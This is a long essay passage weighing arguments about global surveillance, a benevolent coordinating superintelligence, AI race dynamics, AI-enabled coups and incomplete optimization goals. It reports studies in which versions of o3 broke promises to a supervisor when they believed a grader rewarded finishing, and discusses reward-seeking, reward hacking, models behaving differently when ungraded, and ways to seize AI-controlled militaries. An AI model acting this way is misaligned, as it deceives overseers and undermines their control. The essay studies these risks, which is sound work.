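The remaining option is to watch everyone. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload encrypted video and audio. AI flags suspicious behaviour to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone. He chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. It would have to be worldwide, because a country that refused could shelter the person who releases the plague. Bostrom compares such a country, even one that refused because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that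 harbours pirates.

He acknowledges that this would be risky. Despots could use the system to suppress rebellion, and ordinary people might become bland and cautious if they thought everything they did was recorded. If a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government, the regime might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Schmachtenberger agrees with almost all of this.

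Bostrom gives no overall verdict, but he argues that the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting to prevent catastrophe. There might be only a week's warning, which is too little time to build a reliable surveillance system, so he considers building one in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use it. But he also thinks a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one from being built in a panic. Schmachtenberger also wants global coordination, but he would not accept the risk of totalitarianism to get it.

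Bostrom's case depends on which catastrophe the surveillance prevents. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Civilization could probably recover from that, but it might not recover from a worldwide tyranny with perfect surveillance. If the system reduced the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.01% but added a 0.1% yearly chance that a tyrant captures it, it would be worthwhile unless the tyranny would be about ten times as bad as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, that trade-off looks attractive to most people. If it is a terrible decade followed by recovery, a tyranny that never ended could easily be ten times as bad. A 0.1% yearly chance also adds up, reaching about 10% in a century and 63% in a thousand years.

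### What Alexander is willing to risk

Alexander saw the same trade-off in *Meditations on Moloch*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, points out that Alexander resolves it by calling for the Gardener. Carlsmith concludes that Alexander "will risk Stalin, at least substantially".

He thinks Yudkowsky often seems willing to do the same. Yudkowsky has argued that somebody would have to use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He doesn't advocate this, and uses it only to show roughly how much power the act would take. Carlsmith asks what else a person with that much power could do.

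That question is missing from Hanson's test, under which the gamble is worth taking if the coordinator's chance of success, *p*, exceeds the value of the future without it, *v*. The test can include tyranny. Let *s* be the chance that the attempt produces a tyranny, and let *T* be how bad the tyranny is, measured against a success worth 1. The gamble is then worth taking only if

*p* − *s* × *T* > *v*.

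If the illustrative 41% chance of success comes with a 10% chance of tyranny, and the tyranny is as bad as a success is good, the gamble is worth 0.31. If the tyranny is five times as bad, the gamble is worth −0.09, and it would be better to do nothing even if competition eventually destroyed everything people value. So Alexander's bleak view of competition justifies the Gardener only if the chance of a terrible ruler is also small.

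Carlsmith has a deeper worry about how rationalists think about power. In a simplified version of Yudkowsky's picture, an agent consists of its goals and its ability to achieve them. If an AI takes over the world to make paperclips, the problem in this picture is its goal, because any sufficiently capable agent would take over if doing so were easy enough. Much political thought instead distrusts people who seek power, even when they say they mean well, and this distrust has produced individual rights and checks and balances. Carlsmith allows that some of it reflects human psychology, since people often want power and status for their own sake. It is an open question how much of this distrust should apply to a machine.

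### The case against a benevolent dictator

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentrated nor widely spread AI power as automatically safe. By its standard, anyone who predicts that concentrated power will lead to permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Schmachtenberger offers such an explanation in the Rebel Wisdom interview *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 2* (2022), which has a chapter titled "Benevolent dictatorship doesn't work" (6:21).

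*The Structural Tension of Global Coordination Systems*, a summary of the talk written with the help of AI, attributes two arguments to him. Its wording can't be taken as his own, but the arguments are clear enough to test. The first is that a dictator who cares about people's welfare gives up some advantages that a ruthless rival outside the dictator's control would take, and so loses to that rival. The second is that, within the dictator's own court, power attracts those who want it most and rewards skill in dominating people over skill in caring for them. Even a good dictator then makes one sensible compromise after another until the original purpose is gone.

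The argument about rivals fits with what Schmachtenberger said on The Great Simplification about developers who each believe they are more ethical than the competition. Each cuts corners to keep someone worse from winning, and the most careful people end up with the least influence.

The argument about the court also has a simple mechanism behind it. Suppose that only 1 official in 100 wants power for its own sake, and that such officials are three times as likely as their colleagues to win each promotion. After five rounds of promotion, they hold about 71% of the top posts:

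3^5 ÷ (3^5 + 99) = 243 ÷ 342.

This can happen without anyone becoming worse along the way. The three-to-one advantage is invented, and a good constitution might reduce or occasionally reverse it. But even a small advantage can compound when people have to win many times to reach the top.

Neither argument works without changes against a coordinating superintelligence. An established singleton has no outside rivals, so the ruthless neighbour who defeats the kind king cannot exist. And an AI doesn't have to climb a hierarchy, reward its supporters or provide for its children. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would share the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers. A good one might deliberately preserve many different societies within its borders, so that people could compare them. (Whether an AI's own goals would stay good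 is a separate problem.)

These replies are strong, but they apply only once a well-behaved AI is securely in charge, and somebody has to put it there first. Bostrom himself notes that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky when its opponents still have significant power. If B believes that its rival A will have a superintelligence in a year that makes B powerless forever, B has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the project before then. To protect the project, A may need secrecy, tight military control and emergency powers. The project then has outside rivals and human officials again, so both of Schmachtenberger's arguments apply.

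### When the ruler no longer needs other people

The people in charge of such an AI would not depend on others who can refuse to obey, unlike every monarch and dictator so far. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the briefcases that controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, according to a footnote in Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". The coup still collapsed within days, in part because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

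Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, studies how AI might change this. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he discusses a paper he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that traditional coups need many conspirators, while a few people with very advanced AI might manage alone. A smaller group is also much more likely to keep its plot secret. If each person who has to know has a 2% chance of exposing the plot, it has about a 2% chance of staying secret with 200 people and about a 90% chance with five.

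*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to take over AI systems that control a military. An insider could give them hidden instructions. A foreign enemy could break in and gain control of the weapons instead of just disabling them. Or the people already in office could use the systems to stay in power, in a "self-coup". A coordinating superintelligence would be open to the same kinds of attack while people were still building it, and seizing it would bring far more power than seizing any one country's army.

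An AI that is "aligned" in the sense that it reliably does what its makers want will also help them seize power if they want that. An AI aligned with humanity as a whole should refuse. But the people who train it could change its goals before it was able to resist, and they might easily persuade themselves that the change was for everyone's good. A group that relies on AI to take over a country would also have to give it weapons and authority, and few other people would be left to restrain it. If the group had misjudged the AI, it would already have most of what it needed to take over for itself.

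Bostrom argues that a ruler who no longer needed human cooperation could kill a large part of the population and stay in power. Today a government that did this would usually face revolt and economic collapse, but a loyal AI police force would prevent the revolt and robots would keep the economy running. He adds that the ruler would have less reason to kill anyone, since the police would guarantee the regime's safety and automation could make everyone rich at little cost. This is somewhat reassuring, but everyone's life would still depend on the ruler's preferences.

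Power can be seized gradually, without a coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes companies that build AI for their own use and gradually acquire intelligence and cyber capabilities once limited to states, without the democratic checks. Governments might come to depend on these companies for strategic decisions before anyone had planned to take power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes such gradual consolidation as probably more plausible than a coup. Elected leaders who weaken their own democracies already cause more democratic decline than classic coups do, and they can use AI even if it has no ambitions of its own.

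Money can concentrate power gradually too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that when growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same growth path. If growth stayed at 10% a year, a group one year ahead of its rival would stay 10% richer. But if growth rose from 10% in the first year to 20%, 40%, 80% and then 160%, the group would start 10% richer and be 2.6 times as rich four years later.

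The usual protection against seizures of power is to divide the means of coercion, for instance by having several armed forces under separate commanders. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies this to computing and finds that it helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Suppose a court, a parliament and an independent auditor can each order the shutdown of a central AI, but all three orders have to go through the company that runs the datacentres. The company can then block them all.

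Bostrom proposes a related safeguard for surveillance, requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system can operate. The same safeguard could ease the dilemma for a central AI. Suppose five keyholders each have a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 95% chance of responding in time to a real emergency. If all five must agree, the chance that corrupt keyholders can misuse the AI by themselves is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that all five respond in time is only 77%. If any three are enough, the chance of a timely response rises to 99.9%, but the chance of corrupt control rises to about 0.9%. Neither arrangement removes the conflict between preventing catastrophe and preventing tyranny, but the second comes much closer than a single ruler would. These figures assume the five are independent. If they all rely on the same AI to detect emergencies, whoever controls that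 AI may not need to corrupt any of them.

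## Whether rivals in a race can build a benevolent coordinator

A benevolent coordinator can be captured only if somebody builds one first. Schmachtenberger doubts that anyone will, because he expects the race between companies and states to shape what they build. If he is right, the AI will have competitive goals before it is powerful enough to stop the race.

### How an AI could inherit its builder's goals

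In their 2023 conversation, Hagens suggests to Schmachtenberger that profit is the goal of the people who control an AI, not of the AI itself. Schmachtenberger replies that an AI's goal is whatever people code as its "objective function", the score the AI is trained to raise. But these people work for an organization and develop the AI to serve its goals. A military laboratory pursues national security, a university group tries to advance its field, and a public company has to maximize profit. So he first asks whether the organization's own goals are wise.

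He objects to what each of these goals leaves out, without claiming that the goals are bad. A more capable AI, he argues, does more damage to whatever its goal leaves out. A group that wants its superintelligence to serve "the thriving of all life in perpetuity" must therefore have that goal itself. Few organizations could pass this test, because it excludes any that put one nation ahead of the others, or that have to satisfy shareholders every quarter or voters at the next election.

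Competition affects who builds superintelligence. Hagens asks why a company would pursue a technology that might kill everyone, including its shareholders. Schmachtenberger compares this to countries seeking nuclear weapons even though each new arsenal makes it more likely that everyone dies. He adds that the people who rush ahead are those who focus more on the opportunity than on the risk. Money and ego make it easier for them to believe that the risk is small. Governments hesitate to restrain them because growth pays for armies and alliances, and because China might not restrain its own companies.

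Even modest caution can be a serious disadvantage in a race. Suppose two companies are equally talented, but one spends a fifth of its effort on safety work that makes its AI no more capable. After five years, it will be where its rival was after four. The real disadvantage may be smaller, since some safety work makes an AI more predictable, which customers also want.

Schmachtenberger concludes that nobody can safely build increasingly general intelligence within capitalism and rivalry between nations. He says a group with the right goal could "possibly" do it, repeating the word for emphasis, and would at least have no incentive to build the wrong thing. When Hagens suggests that charities build it, Schmachtenberger admits that their chances against military and corporate AI don't look good.

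The argument's weak point is its claim that builders must share the goal of what they build. A construction company that only wants money can build an excellent hospital if the buyer knows what a good hospital needs and can inspect the work. Greedy builders are a problem mainly when nobody can check their work. That is a serious worry with a superintelligence, because inspectors would be judging something more capable than they are. But the builders' motives are still only one risk among several, and better inspection could reduce that risk.

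### OpenAI and Anthropic

The Civilization Research Institute, which Schmachtenberger co-founded, offers historical evidence for this pessimism in *Reality Check* (2025), a survey of attempts to improve the world. Its main conclusion is that no past strategy offers a precedent for the change now needed. *Reality Check* argues that the usual remedies tend to create worse problems. Cold War arms agreements, for instance, moved the competition from the number of warheads to the missiles that deliver them. DuPont, the main manufacturer of ozone-damaging CFCs, earned just 2% of its revenue from them, yet it agreed to give them up only after it had patented substitutes that the ban didn't cover.

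The survey's clearest success is the campaign against Guinea worm disease, which needed little more than education, water filters and hygiene, and nobody was making much money from the disease. The Civilization Research Institute infers that a problem is easier to solve when the solution doesn't threaten a major source of profit or restrict a major power. By that reasoning, restraining AI is one of the hardest problems, because it would do both.

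Many of the survey's examples don't show that a remedy failed, however, because they don't compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. The survey describes today's nuclear arsenal as thousands of times deadlier than the one at the start of the Cold War, despite decades of agreements. But only the United States had the bomb then, and it had very few. The world's stockpile has fallen by more than 80% since its peak in the mid-1980s.

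The survey's example from AI is the history of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to prevent the risks of market-driven AI, with $100 million from Elon Musk. After hiring leading researchers for that purpose, it became a for-profit company trying to win the race. Some of its staff left to found Anthropic, saying they wanted to do real safety work. Anthropic then took $450 million from Google and billions from Amazon and became another competitor. The survey repeats a joke from the field that the fastest way to increase AI risk is to start a nonprofit dedicated to solving it.

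The companies' own statements support the outline but not all of the details. When OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, it said it wanted to benefit humanity as a whole, free from any need to make a financial return. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm with capped returns for investors, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The nonprofit kept formal control. OpenAI has said that Musk gave less than $45 million. Schmachtenberger's own version, in the 2023 conversation, is less accurate because he calls OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft. Microsoft was a major investor and held about 27% after OpenAI reorganized in 2025. Anthropic's $450 million was the total of a funding round that Spark Capital led and Google joined.

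In a 2023 statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic justified competing by arguing that some safety research is only possible on the most capable models, so a company that wants to do this research has to build them. It also said that it had trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Roughly as the theory of multipolar traps predicts, the company held back for a while, at some disadvantage to itself, but stopped when its rivals' progress meant that holding back achieved less.

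These two cases show that a sincere founding mission may not keep an organization out of the race. They can't show how often this happens, because the survey chose them for turning out this way. They are also closely related, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and both companies needed the same expensive chips and investors who could pay for them. The cases also don't show how fast AI would have advanced if neither company had existed.

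A third organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed in the opposite direction. Its president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. On Hagens's podcast in December 2025, Soares and Hagens discussed how Yudkowsky founded the institute to build AI as fast as possible, believing that a truly smart AI wouldn't be stupid enough to do anything destructive. Yudkowsky changed his mind, and the institute now campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. But it doesn't build leading AI systems, so Schmachtenberger could count it as further evidence that those who take the risk seriously leave the race to others.

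Soares also provides evidence against one of Schmachtenberger's explanations for the race, that developers are blind to the risk. He cites public estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone, ranging from 2% (Sam Altman of OpenAI) to 25% (Dario Amodei of Anthropic), with Musk at 10–20%. These people are leading the race, so blindness can't be the whole explanation, even if some of them are understating or exaggerating the danger. The estimates fit better with Schmachtenberger's other explanation, that each developer trusts itself more than its rivals.

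### Institutions, purposes and growth

Amodei wrote an essay in early 2026 about how humanity can survive its "technological adolescence", a phrase from Carl Sagan. He compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. In a response that February, Hagens praises Amodei for describing the dangers of his own product but thinks he defines the problem too narrowly.

Hagens argues that most of the harm people do today comes from bad incentives and captured institutions, and very little from a lack of intelligence. He therefore calls institutions the real "alignment layer". It matters who uses an AI system, who audits it and who pays for the harm it causes. Even if a mining company's AI obeyed the company perfectly, people living downstream of the mine would be no better off.

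Hagens also asks what all this intelligence is for. He reads Amodei's essay as describing a good future in which the economy grows 10% to 20% a year. After 30 years, an economy would be 17 times as large at 10% growth and more than 230 times as large at 20%. Hagens doubts that the planet could supply the energy and materials, and finds almost nothing about either in the essay. Growth in money doesn't require equal growth in materials, so these figures don't prove that such growth is impossible, but someone who expects it should explain where the materials would come from.

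Hagens suggests, in what he partly labels as speculation, that governments may no longer feel free to stop developing AI. He thinks some have debts they can't repay by ordinary means and are counting on AI-driven growth to save them. If so, a treaty between rivals would remove only part of the pressure, because a heavily indebted state would want to keep going even if it had no rivals.

Two of his other points are hard to reconcile. He repeats a remark by the systems scientist Dennis Meadows that new tools amplify the priorities of whoever holds them. He also accepts Soares and Yudkowsky's view that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than build them, so a system may end up with strange drives that nobody chose. A system with such drives may not do what its owner wants, in which case it wouldn't amplify the owner's priorities.

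### What a system learns from its rewards

One reply to Schmachtenberger is that a builder's motives don't determine what an AI learns. Soares and Hagens discuss this through an analogy with evolution. Natural selection in effect trained people to pass on their genes, but people invented birth control, and they compete much harder for places at elite universities than for the chance to donate to a sperm bank. They acquired desires, such as those for sex and sugar, that used to go along with having children. Soares expects training to give an AI drives in the same way, for things that merely went along with the goal its makers intended.

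*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) has since tested something close to this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated "grader" scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The paper examines whether the model learns to do what its developers intend or what it believes the grader will reward. Usually nobody can tell which, because a good grader rewards the intended behaviour.

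The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed those preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Since the copies differed only in their documents, any difference in how often they broke the promise had to come from what those documents taught them.

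They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

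In other tests, the documents described harmless preferences, such as whether the grader or the users liked double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model sided more with the grader. Behaviour changed much less over the run when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model had become more responsive specifically to whoever it thought was scoring it.

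This supports the reply, since OpenAI's leaders could want honesty and still get a model that lied when it expected a reward for lying. But it doesn't help the case for a benevolent coordinator. If a company's motives, good or bad, don't automatically pass into its AI, even a company devoted to all life on Earth would face the same difficulty.

The finding also suggests another way for competition to shape the AI. A company under pressure to sell software that finishes jobs will tend to design a grader that rewards finished jobs. Honesty is harder to score, and designing a test for it takes time that a company in a race may not have. On this account, the AI learns from whatever the company could measure and chose to reward before the deadline, rather than inheriting the founders' values or greed. That is different from what Schmachtenberger describes, but he would probably not find it reassuring.

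A model that tracks its grader can also behave very well. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), who worked on the o3 study, gives the example of a model that notices it could cheat on a programming test, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and does the job properly. Meinke calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend.

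That kind of good behaviour would be dangerous in a coordinator. As Højmark and colleagues point out, when no grader is present, nothing makes a reward-seeker behave as its developers intended. A superintelligence that governed the world would have nobody above it to grade it. It might pass every test its developers set and then, once their judgement no longer mattered, behave in ways they had never seen.

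Making an AI more general may worsen the problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to a similar hypothesis.

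A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model starts out 1,000 times more likely to use a habit suited to the task at hand than to reason about the grader, and each reward makes the rewarded approach 10% stronger. If both approaches are rewarded 100 times on a single kind of task, the habit keeps its 1,000-fold lead. If the training is instead split evenly among ten kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit is rewarded only ten times and becomes about 2.6 times as strong. Reasoning about the grader works on every task, so it is still rewarded 100 times and becomes nearly 14,000 times as strong. It ends up about five times as strong as any of the habits. A coordinator would need to handle almost every kind of problem, so its makers would have good reason to train it on as many as possible.

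Other experiments give less reason for pessimism. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model, but it shows that reward-seeking needn't grow in every training run.

Developers can also reward good character directly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) followed up an OpenAI finding that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and a willingness to accept correction improves a model's behaviour well beyond the situations it trained on. The paper reports the same result with one open model, which also held up better when prompts pushed it to play a hostile character. The effect was much weaker with other models. Better scores don't show what a model is pursuing, because a model that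 was seeking reward would also do well on a test of good character. But they are evidence that developers can influence how a model turns out if they make the effort, so it matters how much time they have.

### Slowing down, or building it together

A company far enough ahead could use its lead to get that time. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on such a lead, but not on any change in human nature. Whether the leader would slow down depends on who it thinks might overtake it and how likely it thinks that is.

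Suppose the leader believes that its own AI has a 30% chance of ending in disaster if it rushes and a 10% chance if it takes another six months. It gives its rival's AI a 60% chance of disaster. Let *x* be the chance that the rival overtakes it during those six months. Slowing down is then safer if

10% × (1 − *x*) + 60% × *x* < 30%,

which means that *x* must be below 40%. If the leader thinks worse of its rival and puts that 60% at 90%, *x* must be below 25%. So the more firmly a company believes that it is the responsible one, the less willing it will be to slow down. Secrecy makes this worse, since a leader that can't see into its rivals' laboratories may overestimate how close they are.

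OpenAI promised a more drastic remedy in its 2018 charter. If another safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project. If every company made and kept this promise, the race would end with everyone working on a single project. But OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a rival met those conditions, and a company that has spent billions on winning has strong reasons to decide that its rival doesn't.

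Several governments could avoid a race by merging their projects, so that no member gained by cutting corners to beat another. Schmachtenberger would object that a coalition of states still has goals narrower than the good of all life. That is true, but it may matter less than he thinks. Rivals who distrust each other will each refuse a design that favours someone else, so they may settle on one that is fairer than any of them would have chosen alone. Many constitutions came about in roughly this way. But this protects only those who take part in the bargaining. An agreement between the United States and China might treat both fairly and neglect Nigeria, future generations and every other species.

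The rivals would also need to trust each other before the coordinator existed. They would have to halt their separate projects and check that nobody was continuing in secret, which is the kind of agreement the coordinator was supposed to make possible. One agreement about one technology may be much easier to reach than agreements on everything from fishing to synthetic biology, so the plan isn't circular. But states that could reach that one agreement would have escaped the most dangerous trap without a superintelligence, and might reasonably ask whether they still needed to build one.

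### Why Soares also wants to stop

Many rationalists no longer want anyone to build the coordinating superintelligence that Alexander hoped for in his essay. Soares spent about ten years on technical alignment because it seemed easier than persuading people to stop. AI advanced faster than that work did, and he now wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, verified by monitoring chips and data centres. He and Schmachtenberger agree that development should not go ahead now.

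Their reasons differ. Soares and Hagens divide the alignment problem into three levels: whether the people in charge want something good, whether they are wise enough to ask for something with good consequences, and whether they can make an AI that does what they ask. Schmachtenberger worries most about the first two, though he also takes the third seriously. Soares thinks the third makes the others almost irrelevant for now. He argues that a superintelligence built with present methods will pursue something its builder didn't intend, whether that person is good or bad. He compares the builders to alchemists in the year 1100 who will kill everyone if they try to make gold and fail. Making gold is possible, but they are nowhere near knowing how.

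Soares and Hagens also disagree about the trap. Hagens thinks the main obstacle is the drive for power and the lack of any government able to handle a problem of this size. Soares accepts that heads of companies face a prisoner's dilemma, since none of them can stop the others. He thinks it binds world leaders less, because they can shut the companies down. He believes most of these leaders don't yet understand the danger.

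If both sides were convinced that any superintelligence would kill its makers too, neither would gain anything by racing, as with mutually assured destruction. But if either side's leader thinks that the danger is exaggerated, or that their own scientists are better than everyone else's, that side still has a reason to race.

Soares otherwise likes technology and credits it with much of what is good in civilization. He expects people to learn from their mistakes, as scientists always have, as long as the first mistake doesn't kill everyone. He compares AI development to a car speeding toward a cliff with gold at the bottom, and he wants to stop the car and find another way down to the gold. Schmachtenberger would ask who will get the benefits of AI and what they will do with them.

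This would become a practical disagreement if somebody solved the technical problem. Soares says an AI that did exactly what a company told it would create a large moral hazard, but that this would be a far better problem than the one people have now. Schmachtenberger thinks this would be the most dangerous moment, because a company or a state could then pursue its narrow goals with almost unlimited skill.

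## Whether an optimizer's goal can cover everything that matters

Even if builders solved the technical problem and wanted what is best for all life, they would still have to give their AI a goal. Schmachtenberger thinks any goal they could write down would omit something important, and that an AI powerful enough to govern the world would damage whatever they omitted.

### The measures nobody listed

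In their 2023 conversation, Schmachtenberger and Hagens consider what goals would be worth pursuing with a superintelligence's power. Schmachtenberger rules out economic output, because war and addiction both increase it. He argues that adding measures of inequality, carbon emissions and so on wouldn't solve the problem, because plenty of life lies outside any ten or even a hundred measures, and an AI could harm that life to improve them. More effort wouldn't complete the list, since some of the things that belong on it are still unknown. Borrowing from the *Tao Te Ching*, he concludes that "the metric set that is definable is not the right metric set".

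Schmachtenberger's examples come mostly from human institutions. An agency that fights hunger may have to show each year how many people it fed. It can raise that number with fertilizers and pesticides that ruin topsoil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea. This can happen without bad intent, because the agency's next budget depends on the number. In a 2024 conversation with Hagens, he adds that DDT did kill mosquitoes, lead did stop engines from knocking, and a school can raise its test scores while its pupils become suicidal.

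These cases show that people often act on incomplete lists, but not that a list must stay incomplete. Researchers eventually found the damage from DDT and lead, largely by measuring more things. However, leaded petrol was on sale somewhere in the world from the 1920s until 2021. If an AI can transform the world in a few years, finding the missing measure after fifty would do little good.

### Intelligence and wisdom

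Schmachtenberger defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which even a slime mould has to some degree. A goal concerns a limited group over a limited time, and pursuing it requires a simplified model of the world. Wisdom, as he uses the word, concerns the whole and involves recognizing the difference between what scores best on the chosen measures and what someone should do.

He thinks wisdom nearly always involves restraint. As he tells it, peoples of the Pacific Northwest who invented better fishing hooks had rules to spend less time fishing rather than catch more fish. They needed intelligence to invent the hooks, but they arrived at the rules by asking what the fish were for.

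He also uses the example of the Sabbath. Anyone who works seven days a week gets ahead of those who rest, so without a rule everyone ends up working. A compulsory day off prevents this and gives people time to think about which goals are worth having. The example supports the rationalists' case more than he may intend. The rule works because it binds everyone at once, and he points out that Leviticus made violations punishable by death. A coordinating superintelligence could enforce such a rule across the world. With no rivals, it could also show restraint without being overtaken.

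Schmachtenberger credits the physicist David Bohm with the best account of the underlying problem. In recorded conversations with the spiritual teacher Jiddu Krishnamurti, Bohm traced humanity's troubles to a consciousness that perceives parts instead of wholes. People who see the world as separate parts can benefit one part at another's expense, because they care less about the other or don't notice that the two are connected.

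The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist develops a similar idea in *The Master and His Emissary*. In Schmachtenberger's summary, the "master" is a capacity to perceive an undivided whole without words or models. The "emissary" picks out whatever is useful for a goal and works out how to get more of it. The emissary should serve the master, but it became so effective that it took over. Schmachtenberger sees AI as the emissary's abilities growing exponentially with nothing wiser controlling them.

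This describes a common human failing well, but wisdom may not need to be a separate capacity. People also discover what they have overlooked by ordinary means, such as listening to a neighbour's complaint or checking a river for dead fish.

### A budget of ten

An optimizer can leave a society worse off if its goal omits something that matters. Suppose a society divides a budget of 10 between a good *x*, which it measures, and a good *y*, which it doesn't. The true value of the result is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before. An even split is best and gives √5 + √5 = 4.47. An optimizer that maximizes only *x* spends the whole budget on it and gives √10 = 3.16. It correctly reports that *x* is double what the even split would provide, but the total value is 29% lower.

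Measuring *y* too would still leave out any good that nobody has thought of. Suppose *z* is such a good, and the society starts with 4 of *x* and 3 each of *y* and *z*. An official now demands 7 of *x*.

| | *x* | *y* | *z* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5.46 |
| Neither *y* nor *z* protected | 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.10 |
| Only *y* protected | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4.38 |

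When neither *y* nor *z* is protected, the optimizer happens to take equally from both. Once somebody measures and protects *y*, the optimizer has to take everything from *z*. This does more damage overall, because each unit of *z* taken is worth more than the one before.

But adding measures to the goal can prevent most of the loss. With 100 goods of this kind and a goal that covers only ten, an optimizer achieves about 32% of the best possible value. If the goal covers 99, it achieves 99.5%, although the last good gets nothing, which is terrible for anyone who depended on it. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't support Schmachtenberger's claim that a hundred measures would still permit the destruction of life.

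His argument also needs the premise that some of the omitted goods are essential and irreplaceable. He provides it elsewhere in the conversation, when he and Hagens discuss food. Calcium can't replace magnesium, and people can eat far too many calories while lacking the nutrients they need. If the hundredth good is breathable air, the other 99 are soon worthless without it. So the danger of an incomplete list depends less on how much it omits than on whether it omits something people can't do without.

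Schmachtenberger also argues that almost any single value becomes monstrous if pushed far enough. Someone who cared only about honesty would tell the Nazis at the door where the Jews were hiding. This is a good reason not to maximize one value alone, but it isn't a reason to avoid maximizing a balanced combination of values. An optimizer dividing 10 units between *x* and *y* to maximize the full formula √*x* + √*y* would choose 5 of each, though finding the right formula for real values is difficult.

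### When the losses have no limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general version of this argument. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a robot. The robot's score, a proxy for what the person wants, rises with the attributes the person described and does not depend on the rest. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources.

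They first show that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its list will be as low as it can go. If any were higher, the robot could trade a little of it for more of something on the list. This needn't be a disaster, because the lowest possible level of some attributes may be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which pursuing an incomplete proxy ends in disaster. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh all the gains. If both conditions hold, a robot that pursues any incomplete proxy for long enough will end up below any given level of well-being, however low. The square-root example doesn't meet the second condition, because a world with no *y* is still worth 3.16. A world without breathable air comes much closer to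 meeting it.

The first condition usually holds when each extra unit of a good matters less than the last. It fails when goods are interchangeable. If *x* and *y* were two currencies with a fixed exchange rate, we could put everything into *x* without losing any value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score only revenue and engagement. True value rises at first and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of measures. The early rise is dangerous because a trial that ended during it would look like a success.

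A complete list can also fail if its weights are slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a goal that gives a small reward for something useful only as a means, such as money. Suppose that reaching the real aim earns 100 points but is followed by about 1,000 steps with no reward, an average of about 0.1 points per step. If holding the means earns 5 points a step, the optimizer does best by holding it forever and never pursuing the real aim, even though the builders gave that aim 20 times the weight.

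These results are about optimizers that pursue a fixed score as far as they can. In the square-root example, a system told to bring *x* to 7 and then stop would leave 3 for *y*, for a value of 4.38 out of a possible 4.47. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) surveys earlier work on limiting how strongly a system optimizes and on having it learn its goal from people. Most rationalist replies to Schmachtenberger take the second approach.

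### Goals that are not lists

Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more, doesn't require a complete list of what matters. If people would care about something once they understood it, the goal already includes it, even if nobody has heard of it yet, much as "everyone in this building" includes people whose names the speaker doesn't know.

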